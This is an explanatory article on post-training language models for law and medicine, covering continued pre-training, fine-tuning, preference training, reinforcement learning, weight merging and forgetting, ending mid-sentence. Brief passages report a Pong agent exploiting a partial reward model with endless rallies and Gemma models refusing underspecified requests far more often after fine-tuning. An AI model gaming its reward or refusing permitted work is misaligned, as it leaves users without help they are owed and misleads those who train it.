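# Post-training language models for specialised domains, and using the same methods on agents that act

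## Base models, post-training and agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers build one in two phases. During pre-training, they train the network on a very large collection of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions come close to the actual text. During post-training, they train the same network further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset for a purpose such as legal research or medical advice. Researchers now apply the same steps to systems that act, such as characters in video games, robot arms and language models that operate software.

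### What a base model learns

A *base model* is a model that has only been pre-trained. Pre-training takes most of the computation. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figures for its large 2020 model, GPT-3. Pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the first stage of post-training took 4.9 and the last took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Post-training turned a text predictor into an assistant and added less than two per cent to the computation, though this figure leaves out the cost of the human labels.

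That small addition matters because the two phases have different objectives. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following "the user's instructions helpfully and safely".

A contract question illustrates the gap. Clause 12 of a supply contract allows either side to end it on thirty days' written notice. Clause 18 requires notices to go by courier and excludes email. The buyer emailed a notice on 1 March and asks whether it may refuse a delivery due on 10 April. On these two clauses, it may not, because the email did not count as notice. The buyer should send a fresh notice by courier.

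Given the clauses and the question, a base model produces a plausible continuation of the document, which could be a second exam question, a forum reply from someone who never read clause 18, or a careful memo. Its training data contains all of these, so it gives each some probability. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same weakness in models trained to imitate human-written summaries. The training objective pushes the model to put probability on every human example, including poor ones, and does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. Agents trained by imitation have the same problem. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model trained on recordings of people playing a video game also learns to play like novices and like people trying to spoil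 the match.

The base model often already has the useful knowledge, and a well-built prompt can draw some of it out. Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation gives a rough measure of how much prompting helps. Human judges preferred the post-trained version of GPT-3 to the plain one 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the plain model a prompt with worked examples, the figure fell to 71 per cent, which left most of the gap in place.

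### The usual order of post-training

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of its OLMo models, so outsiders can follow the whole training sequence. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the stages for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Supervised fine-tuning follows mid-training, a late phase of next-token training on selected text. Preference training and two rounds of reinforcement learning come next, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. For the seven-billion-parameter version, *mSFT* (2026) lists 150 billion tokens of mid-training, 939,334 example answers for supervised fine-tuning and 366,700 preference pairs. A developer who wants a legal or medical model usually adds training on documents from the field before supervised fine-tuning.

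We can ask the model the buyer's question after each stage. The replies below are illustrative; a real model may give the right answer a stage earlier, or never.

**Continued pre-training** trains the model to predict the next token in documents from the field, such as judgments, statutes and contracts. The resulting model has more of the field's knowledge but still only continues text. Given the buyer's question, it is more likely to produce something like a practitioner's note on notice clauses, perhaps with the rule that courts hold parties to the delivery method they agreed on, but it may still not answer the buyer.

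Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than a hundred small models from scratch for *EvoLM* to see what continued pre-training contributes, using mathematics as the specialised field. A one-billion-parameter model that went straight from general pre-training to training on example answers solved 6 per cent of a set of school maths problems. The same model solved 21 per cent when 50 billion tokens of continued pre-training, most of them mathematical text, were added between those two stages.

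**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts. The model then responds to a question instead of extending it. The buyer now gets a tidy reply: "Yes, the thirty days ran out on 31 March; see clause 12." The form is right, but the conclusion is wrong because it does not account for clause 18. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) attributes improved benchmark scores after instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions, largely to the model becoming able to use knowledge it already had when given ordinary prompts.

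**Preference training** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label showing which answer is better. For example, a lawyer compares the tidy "yes" with a reply that draws on clause 18 and recommends a courier, and picks the second. Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores new answers, or train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Either way, the resulting language model writes more answers of the preferred kind.

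Preference training can have a sizeable effect even when the data contains no new facts. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT on one public set of preference pairs. Its average score over 14 benchmarks rose from 50.1 to 54.0, and its score for following explicit instructions rose from 72.5 to 80.4. However, the preference labels are noisy. In four of the five public datasets they examined, an independent reward model's choice matched the label for only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Some of the mismatched pairs may be near-ties, and the reward model also makes mistakes.

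**Reinforcement learning** (RL) trains a model on its own attempts rather than on example answers. Developers supply prompts and a way of scoring, the model writes its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the buyer's question comes with a known answer, a program can check that the reply concludes "no" and cites clause 18. A score that a program can check this way is called a verifiable reward. No program can grade the letter of advice that should follow, so developers have a second model score it against a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. After training on enough questions of this kind, the model should look for a notice clause more reliably.

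Much of what RL adds may be dependability. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, longer RL kept raising the share of correct attempts on problems the model could already solve. Beyond four passes through the data, though, the chance that at least one attempt in sixteen was correct fell sharply. They interpret this as the model more consistently producing solutions it already had, without becoming able to solve a wider range of problems. In models that had skipped continued pre-training, RL sometimes left results worse than SFT alone. These were small models trained on mathematics, so the numbers may not hold for a large legal model, but RL's dependence on earlier stages is a reason to be careful when a developer credits a result to the last stage alone.

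Developers usually follow this order but sometimes depart from it. Ai2's own *Olmo 3* (2025) includes a branch that applies RL directly to the base model. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by RL with no SFT beforehand, and that the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

### Base model and starting model

The *starting model* is the checkpoint from which a developer begins to specialise. It may be a base model or one that someone else has already post-trained. Authors often use "base" for both. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work, calls Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B the base model but states that it is an instruction-tuned reasoning model. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the "shared base" of the Olmo 3 family has already gone through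 a round of SFT. *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) describes Japanese financial models built on two starting models: Qwen3-14B-Base, a true base model, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI post-trained before release.

Developers of specialised models like to start from a post-trained model because someone else has already paid for the general skills. Chen and colleagues put the GPU cost of the final training run for their large model at under $450,000, although they estimate that total development cost about $40 million.

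But starting from a model that has already been post-trained makes the final score harder to interpret. Thomson-1.0-Large averages 78.4 on the company's legal tests, level with much better-funded models, but the Qwen model it started from already averages 73.3. The specialisation therefore accounts for about five points, and nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much of the rest comes from pre-training and how much from Alibaba's own post-training. Anyone judging a domain model needs the starting model's score as well as the final one.

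Starting from a post-trained model also changes the effects of each training stage. Raw documents look nothing like the conversations that taught the model to follow instructions, and training on them can weaken that ability. Chen and colleagues found that continued pre-training disproportionately damaged skills from earlier post-training, and they repaired the damage by merging, which here means averaging the new weights with the old. They also mixed instruction-style examples into the documents instead of running a separate SFT stage, which had quickly eroded general ability in their trials. Merging also restored instruction-following in the German medical models of *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), but the merged models tended to mix languages and ramble.

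Another way around the problem is to train the base model and transfer the result to the instruction-tuned model. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), a study of Portuguese well-drilling reports, compares this with training the instruction-tuned model directly. Both methods train an adapter, a small set of added weights. In the transfer method, the adapter is trained on the matching base model and then attached to the instruction-tuned one, which is possible because the two models' weights are so similar. There is also some evidence that older findings on true base models may apply to instruction-tuned ones. Chen and colleagues tested their choices of training documents on both kinds of model and saw similar effects after merging the weights.

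### Agents, environments, policies and trajectories

The vocabulary for systems that act comes from reinforcement learning, and the video game Pong illustrates it. The *agent* is the player that controls one paddle. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, here the game program, including the ball and the opponent. At each step the agent receives an observation, the picture on the screen, and responds with an action (up, down or stay). The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. In modern systems it is a neural network. A *trajectory* is the record of alternating observations and actions in one attempt, from the serve to the end of the game. A reward scores the agent's play, and in Pong the points can serve as the reward.

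A language model fits the same scheme. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treat the model's distribution over continuations as a policy and tune it with RL. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as one action. The attempt ends when the model emits an end marker, and the only reward comes then, for the complete text. In the buyer's case, the observation is the contract, the question and the reply so far. Nothing else in that environment changes while the model writes, whereas in Pong the ball keeps moving. Once the model can query a case-law database and read the results, it has an environment that responds to its actions.

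### From simulated robots to text and back

Training on human comparisons, now familiar from chatbots, entered modern deep learning as a way to train agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was motivated by tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where people can recognise a good performance but cannot easily write a formula for one. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices, RL trained the policy on the predicted score, and the contractors compared new clips as the policy improved.

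With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did with RL on the true reward. On Atari games, the method often fell short even with 5,500 comparisons, and the Qbert agent never got past the first level. The researchers also trained a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons gathered in under an hour. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal.

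Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pre-trained language models two years later. For short passages in a chosen style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model 86 per cent of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In response, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers more closely and used larger models. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate examples.

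Ouyang and colleagues then widened the task from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type. They hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for example answers, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for RL. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, made the method famous. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that required the model to stay within a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the models to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, and did not claim that these represented human values at large. A law firm that repeats the procedure would be aligning its model to the preferences of its own lawyers.

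In 2024, Jelley and colleagues applied the procedure to agents again, training a character in a console game. Christiano and colleagues had already trained agents using human comparisons, but those agents started from random weights. Pre-training was the main addition from language models. The new agent first learned to imitate more than a year's worth of recorded human play, then went through fine-tuning, preference and RL stages in the same order as a chatbot.

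Two questions follow from this history. The first is whether post-training a language model on a field's documents and judgements makes it better at the field's work than its starting model and the best general models, and how much general skill and safety it loses. The second is whether the same procedure still works for agents, where each output is an action that changes the next observation.

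## Adding domain knowledge without losing general skills

A legal model needs facts that appeared rarely or never in its starting model's training data, such as a local filing rule or the holding in an obscure appeal. Continued pre-training adds them by training the model to predict the next token in legal documents. The hard parts are preparing the text and preserving the skills the model already had. Chen and colleagues describe both in detail for Thomson.

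### Preparing the documents

Thomson Reuters and its partner DatologyAI, a data-curation company, began with more than 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text. The proprietary part included decades of news, contracts, regulatory filings, statutes and case law. The two companies cut the text to 200 billion tokens, about one per cent of the original.

The pipeline converts every source to one format, removes exact duplicates and caps documents at 256,000 tokens. It then deletes test material by searching for 13-grams (runs of thirteen consecutive words or tokens) that also occur in a benchmark. This has to happen early because a later step increases the share of documents that resemble the model's intended tasks, which benchmark questions closely resemble. Exact matching could still miss a paraphrased test question. Quality filters then drop text that is very short, repetitive or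 badly formatted.

A smaller team can select the data with a classifier. For the German medical models in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, a large language model labelled about 260,000 web pages as medical or not. The researchers trained a much smaller model on those labels and used it to filter 428 million German pages down to 7.3 million, which took about 400 GPU-hours. The classifier filters only by topic, so medical misinformation can end up in the training data.

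Thomson's pipeline also rewrites dense documents as lessons. In one example, the source is a court opinion on whether prisoners can use habeas corpus, a petition against unlawful detention, to challenge a move to another prison. The original is continuous prose, full of citations and stray page numbers. The rewritten version sets out the scenario, lists the legal questions, answers them one at a time and ends with study questions and model answers. It keeps the holding that prisoners cannot use habeas corpus to challenge a transfer unless it brings "a quantum change in the level of custody".

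The lesson format resembles the question-and-answer data used in post-training, so it disturbs a post-trained model less than raw text would. However, the rewriting model can introduce errors. Chen and colleagues had people evaluate the candidate rewriting models, but not each rewritten document. They plan to target hallucination in synthetic data in their next round.

### Replay and the learning rate

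The finished mixture contains roughly equal parts proprietary documents, synthetic rewrites and *replay*, which is general material that keeps training the model on its old skills. Thomson's replay data consists of web text, mathematics, code, multilingual text and a small amount of instruction data.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for including examples of the old behaviour in the training data. In its simplified setting, the model divides its probability between an old behaviour and a new one. Training that imitates only new examples ends with no probability on the old behaviour. If a tenth of the examples show the old behaviour, the best fit to the data keeps a tenth of the probability on it.

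The quality of the replay text matters too. Chen and colleagues developed their recipe on two eight-billion-parameter models, using public documents in place of the company's own. When they replaced a public replay set with a curated one, average coding scores rose by 5.4 percentage points and scores on a set of biomedical reading questions by 7.2.

However, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, point out that developers who download a model rarely have the data it was trained on. Any replay set is then a small sample of unknown training data, and behaviour outside that sample can drift because replay doesn't protect it.

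The *learning rate* sets how far each update moves the weights. Chen and colleagues chose it by comparing short pilot runs that differed only in learning rate. Training was unstable at the highest rates and too slow at the lowest, so they chose the intermediate rate with the lowest stable loss. Each update in the full run used about 4.2 million tokens. After a warm-up, the rate fell in proportion to one over the square root of the step number. This does not depend on the total length of the run, so the team could extend training without redesigning the schedule. Over the last fifth of the training budget, the rate fell linearly to its minimum.

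### What the training damages, and how to measure it

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, but the training loss measures only how well it predicts the current documents. An update that improves its prediction of court judgments can also change weights that help it answer questions or keep to a requested format, and the loss does not show the damage. A post-trained model has much more of this behaviour to lose than a base model, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that skills from earlier post-training suffered most. In the buyer's case, the model might learn the law on notice clauses but stop following a request to answer in two sentences.

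A test of factual knowledge would miss that. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines forgetting as any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability. Its suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups. "Can" covers what the model can do when well prompted, including in other languages. "Will" covers what it does by default, such as how much it writes and when it refuses. "How" covers how it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool calls and citations. Each score is a percentage change from the starting model. A fall of more than 5 per cent counts as moderate and one of more than 20 per cent as catastrophic.

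Testing a wider range of skills can reveal forgetting that narrower tests would miss. After one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was post-trained on legal data, its scores for general knowledge and instruction-following each rose by less than one per cent, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4 per cent.

Across seven models, SFT did the most damage. Gemma models became far more likely to refuse requests that left out some detail, with compliance down 55 per cent, and their answers became 39 per cent shorter. Some of these changes are a matter of preference, since a law firm may want shorter answers. Training on general instructions instead of legal ones did not reliably reduce forgetting, so the specialised content was not the main cause. Chen and colleagues used CapTrack to monitor Thomson during development and kept a separate set of tests for the final evaluation, though some of the benchmarks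 overlap.

### Merging the new weights with the old

Merging repairs much of the damage without further training. In its simplest form, it takes a point on the straight line between the model before continued pre-training and the model after it:

new weights = old + λ(trained − old)

The coefficient λ ranges from 0, which restores the old model, to 1, which keeps the trained one. Suppose one weight was 0.50 before training and 0.80 after. With λ = 0.2, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.56. A second weight that fell from 0.30 to 0.10 ends at 0.26. The same calculation applies to every weight in the network.

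Chen and colleagues tested whether developers could train more gently in the first place instead of undoing most of the movement by merging. They used four learning rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and four token budgets of 20, 40, 100 and 200 billion. They merged each resulting model with its predecessor at ratios from 1:9 (λ = 0.1) to 10:0 (no merging), then gave the models the same amount of post-training. They measured training strength by multiplying the learning rate by the number of tokens, which makes the strongest run a hundred times as strong as the weakest.

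The best results came from strong training followed by a conservative merge, which keeps only a small share of the new weights. These models beat the gently trained ones on both legal work and general skills. They also beat a model with the same post-training but no continued pre-training. The published comparison uses standardised scores, so it shows the ranking but not the gain in benchmark points.

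This is surprising because a gentle run could also take the first weight in the numerical example from 0.50 to 0.56. If training moved all the weights along one straight line, gentle training and scaled-back strong training would produce the same model. The sweep implies that they produce different models, so the direction of the total change must differ. One plausible explanation is that a long, strong run finds changes that encode the field's knowledge and still work when scaled down, whereas a short run mostly picks up the style of the documents.

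### Low-rank adaptation and other gentle methods

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is the best-known way to limit how much a model changes. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A typical layer might contain a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only B and A, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the number in W. Here 16 is the *rank*, and a higher rank allows more complicated corrections but uses more memory.

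LoRA saves computation, but it did not solve forgetting in the Thomson experiments. Chen and colleagues tested LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs, and each method reduced the loss of general skill but weakened the gain in legal skill by a similar amount. After post-training, none of the resulting models was better on either measure than a model that had skipped continued pre-training.

Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off for LoRA, with higher ranks improving legal performance but increasing forgetting. They also found it for merging, which seems to contradict the Thomson result. Three of the four researchers also worked on Thomson, so the difference probably lies in the set-up. Thede and colleagues merged models that had been through SFT on only 60,000 examples, while Thomson's merged models had been trained on up to 200 billion tokens and then went through further post-training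 before the comparison. Merging may help only when there is a lot of new knowledge to keep and a later stage to restore general skills, but the evidence for that combination comes from one developer.

### Why imitation forgets more than reinforcement learning

After merging, Thomson goes straight to preference training. It skips the separate SFT stage, which had eroded general ability in trials even with varied examples and replay. Thede and colleagues also found less forgetting with DPO than with SFT. Under matched training conditions, average forgetting was 2.7 per cent after DPO and 12.7 per cent after SFT. Thomson still learns from example answers through the rewritten documents, replay and an imitation term in the preference training.

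In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest why some training methods cause less forgetting. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using SFT in some runs and RL in others, and tried dozens of settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their earlier skills, while the SFT models lost a substantial part. The difference was largest in mathematics.

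Their explanation uses *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new distribution q and an old one p, it is the sum over all outputs y of q(y) × log[q(y)/p(y)]. Suppose the starting model answers the buyer's question with a correct memo 60 per cent of the time, a correct letter 10 per cent of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. RL samples these answers and reinforces the correct ones. If this removes the errors without changing the ratio of memos to letters, the memo's share rises to 86 per cent and the letter's to 14. The KL divergence is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. An SFT dataset that contains only correct letters trains the model to write a letter every time, with a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both models now always answer correctly, but the SFT model has moved much further from the starting model.

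Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward settles on the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. They then tested whether distance from the starting model, measured as KL divergence on the new task, predicts forgetting. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition task and 71 per cent in the language models. For the image task, they also built an ideal SFT dataset, with labels that were correct and as close as possible to the model's existing answers. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This is good evidence that RL's benefit comes from the distribution the model learns, which SFT can match if its examples are well chosen.

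Later work supports part of this account. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton study, compared SFT and RL on Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters and again found that RL caused less forgetting. Many RL methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most of the experiments. The benefit came from training on the model's own current answers. SFT on answers that the model had generated once, before training, still caused considerable forgetting. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and was more efficient than full RL.

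Other tests have found limits:

- KL divergence is an unreliable predictor when the aim is to add facts. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on a biomedical one. Each correlation rests on only six measurements.
- RL can be slow. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which compares the two methods on science questions, RL preserved more of the model's internal circuits, while SFT learned the new task faster.
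- RL can also forget. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models on a sequence of image-and-text tasks released in 2025 and found serious forgetting under both methods. They argue that earlier studies used old datasets which the models had probably met in pre-training.

Luo and colleagues challenge the central claim of the KL explanation. They prove an upper bound on the drop in an old task's score, which grows with the square root of the KL divergence on the old task's inputs. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when the two tasks are similar. In their experiments, penalising divergence on the new task slowed learning without preventing forgetting. Models can also forget how to solve problems from the task they are being trained on, even within a single RL run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026)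 tracks individual maths and coding problems during training and finds that models become unable to solve some they could solve earlier. Replaying the model's earlier successful attempts reduced the number of problems lost.

RL tends to erode general skills less than SFT does, but it cannot replace training on domain documents. If a particular legal holding was not in the training data, the model is unlikely to sample it, so RL usually has nothing to reinforce.

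### When continued pre-training helps

Among the German medical models, larger ones gained less from adaptation. Continued pre-training and merging raised the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on medical multiple-choice tests from 59.1 to 65.3 per cent, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's from 71.9 to 74.9. When another model judged free-text answers, the adapted Qwen beat its own starting model 66 per cent of the time, and adaptation raised its win rate against the unadapted Mistral from 9 to 31 per cent. The adapted Mistral, however, lost to its own starting model on free-text answers, despite its higher multiple-choice score.

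Side effects also varied by model. The automated judge found mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers from the adapted seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, up from 12 before adaptation, but the Qwen model did not have this problem. Both smaller models became wordier, probably because the training documents were wordy, though they also left out less and contradicted themselves less often. The researchers used a standard merging schedule that they had not tuned for the largest model, and they did no post-training. Thomson had both a tuned schedule and post-training, which may be why continued pre-training worked there on a far larger model.

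In a follow-up on timing, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, the same group (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to German medicine and tested each at 18 points during training. A judge model's preference for the adapted answers reached 90 per cent of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while multiple-choice knowledge took 3.5 billion. Scores for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, but factual accuracy kept improving to the end. The difference in timing narrowly missed statistical significance, and no medical expert checked the answers. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who stops training when the answers start to sound right, because the model may still lack medical knowledge that it would gain from more training.

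Whether adaptation is worthwhile depends on the alternative. The adapted seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 nearly matched the unadapted 14-billion-parameter version, against which its preference score rose from 0.26 to 0.46. This is useful to a hospital whose hardware cannot run the larger model. Gains per unit of computation fell about tenfold from the smallest models to the largest, and the adapted eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored slightly below its starting model in the preference test. Where factual precision matters most, Doll and colleagues suggest adding retrieval, which means looking up trusted medical sources when a question is asked.

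For a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples, a developer may not need continued pre-training. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model directly on financial calculations, medical exam questions and the identification of legal holdings, without replay data. Plain SFT produced large gains on each task but clear losses elsewhere. Their alternative first trains a copy of the model as a teacher, with extra weight on tokens that were hard for the original to predict and a penalty for moving far from the original's distribution. The student then generates its own training text, as in the Princeton experiments, and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns at each token.

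| Field | Starting model (task / general) | Plain SFT (task / general) | Self-specialised teacher (task / general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 34.2 / 57.8 | 61.5 / 50.4 | 59.5 / 55.2 |
| Medicine | 63.2 / 58.1 | 75.8 / 51.7 | 74.2 / 56.7 |
| Law | 69.4 / 59.3 | 82.0 / 53.5 | 80.1 / 58.4 |

Compared with plain SFT, the method loses about two points on the task, recovers about five in general skill, and takes 1.7 times the GPU time. The general score averages only three benchmarks, and it differs by up to 1.5 points between fields for what should be the same untouched starting model. Differences of about a point therefore mean little, but the losses from plain SFT are several times larger.

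## Training on expert preferences

A model that has learned a field's documents may still pick the wrong answer from several that sound equally professional. In the buyer's case, the wrong "yes" and the reply that recommends a courier are both fluent legal prose. A lawyer can usually say which is better faster than they could write another reply. Preference training uses these judgements to update the model's weights.

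### Turning choices into scores

Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking competitors by their results against each other. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, called its reward and written r. The chance that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

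Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95 per cent. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so a reward is meaningful only when compared with that of another answer to the same prompt.

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of token probabilities. Developers train it to give high probability to the choices people made. For one preference pair, the loss is:

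loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the courier reply one point above the wrong "yes", the loss is 0.31. If it scores the courier reply one point below, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong.

### Limiting how far the model moves

Given a reward model, developers could train the language model simply to score as highly as possible. But the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and it may give high scores to strange ones that no lawyer would pick. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from familiar behaviour:

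maximise: average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of π from before preference training. KL is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over answers, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

An example with two possible answers shows what β does. Suppose the reference model writes the courier reply, which has a reward of 1, 20 per cent of the time and the wrong "yes", which has a reward of 0, 80 per cent of the time. The best policy writes the courier reply 40 per cent of the time with β = 1, 65 per cent with β = 0.5, and almost 100 per cent with β = 0.1. These figures come from a formula that is also the first step towards DPO.

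### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning can optimise this objective, but it needs a separate reward model and new answers throughout training. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains on the pairs directly. The derivation considers one prompt at a time, with y standing for an answer.

For a fixed prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

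Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Now define a new policy that multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Z is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting this definition into the objective and collecting terms gives:

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so π* is the best possible policy. Nobody can compute π* for a real model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write.

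The way round this is to solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards. Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so the same β log Z appears in the reward of the chosen answer and in that of the rejected one. Subtracting one from the other cancels it:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected)

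The log-ratio of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The last step is to put the model in training in place of π* and insert this gap into the reward-model loss:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

Every quantity in this loss is easy to compute. The developer runs both models on both answers and adds up the token log-probabilities.

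DPO's objective is equivalent to the original RL objective only under ideal conditions, including that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the pairs cover the answers the model might give. Real datasets cover far fewer of those answers. RL can also score new answers that the model generates during training, whereas DPO learns only from the answers in its pairs.

### One update, with numbers

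With β = 0.1, the courier reply might have a log-ratio of +2 partway through training, which means the model is about 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The wrong "yes" might have a log-ratio of −3, which means the model is about a twentieth as likely to write it as the reference model is.

- Scaled margin: 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5
- Implied preference probability: σ(0.5) = 0.62
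- Loss: −log σ(0.5) = 0.47

The update raises the log-probability of the courier reply and lowers that of the "yes". The weight on each is β × (1 − 0.62), or about 0.038. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero, so the implied probability was 0.5 and the weight was 0.05. A pair therefore has less influence as the model learns to separate its two answers. If the step moves the log-ratios to +2.2 and −3.4, the margin becomes 0.56, the implied probability 0.64 and the loss 0.45.

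The odds between the two answers had already shifted 148-fold before this step, but the implied preference was only 62 per cent. When β is small, the model can change a lot before the loss levels off.

### When the loss falls but the model gets worse

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose further training takes the log-ratio of the courier reply to −1 and that of the "yes" to −8. The margin rises to 0.7 and the loss drops to 0.40, but the model is now little more than a third as likely to write the good reply as it was before preference training. Because probabilities must add up to one, the probability these two answers lost has gone to other answers, which nobody has compared.

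The repair is to add an SFT term, which rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely in absolute terms:

total loss = DPO loss + α × (−log π(chosen))

Chen and colleagues set α separately for each dataset when training Thomson. They made it large where the chosen answer has to get facts or a format exactly right, and small or zero for style, helpfulness and refusing malicious requests, where many answers would be good and there is little reason to copy the chosen one's wording.

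Length can also distort the loss. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so if every token has a log-ratio of 0.01, a 50-token answer has a total of 0.5 and a 500-token answer a total of 5. The model can then widen the margin through length without any difference in quality. Chen and colleagues divide each sum by the number of tokens, which gives both answers 0.01, and they average the SFT term in the same way. The averages are much smaller than the sums, so β has to be larger to produce the same margin. Averaging also breaks the exact link with the KL-limited objective, because the derivation produces a sum, but developers accept this to make the margin depend less on length.

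### How developers make expert pairs

Paying lawyers to compare every pair would be slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues instead use documents that practitioners have already written for most of the domain data in Thomson's first preference stage, and no practitioner helps generate the pairs. Experts did curate some of the examples in an earlier value re-alignment stage.

A model first checks whether a document has enough substance to support a hard question. A model then writes a question that the document answers. About 30 per cent of the questions call for general reasoning. Others ask how the analysis would change if a fact changed, whether a claim holds, or how the matter looks to a judge, a lawyer or a layperson. Each question must contain all the facts needed to answer it, because the model that answers it never gets the document.

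The document then serves as a hidden answer key, in a procedure called Reasoning with Grounded Critique. It works as follows:

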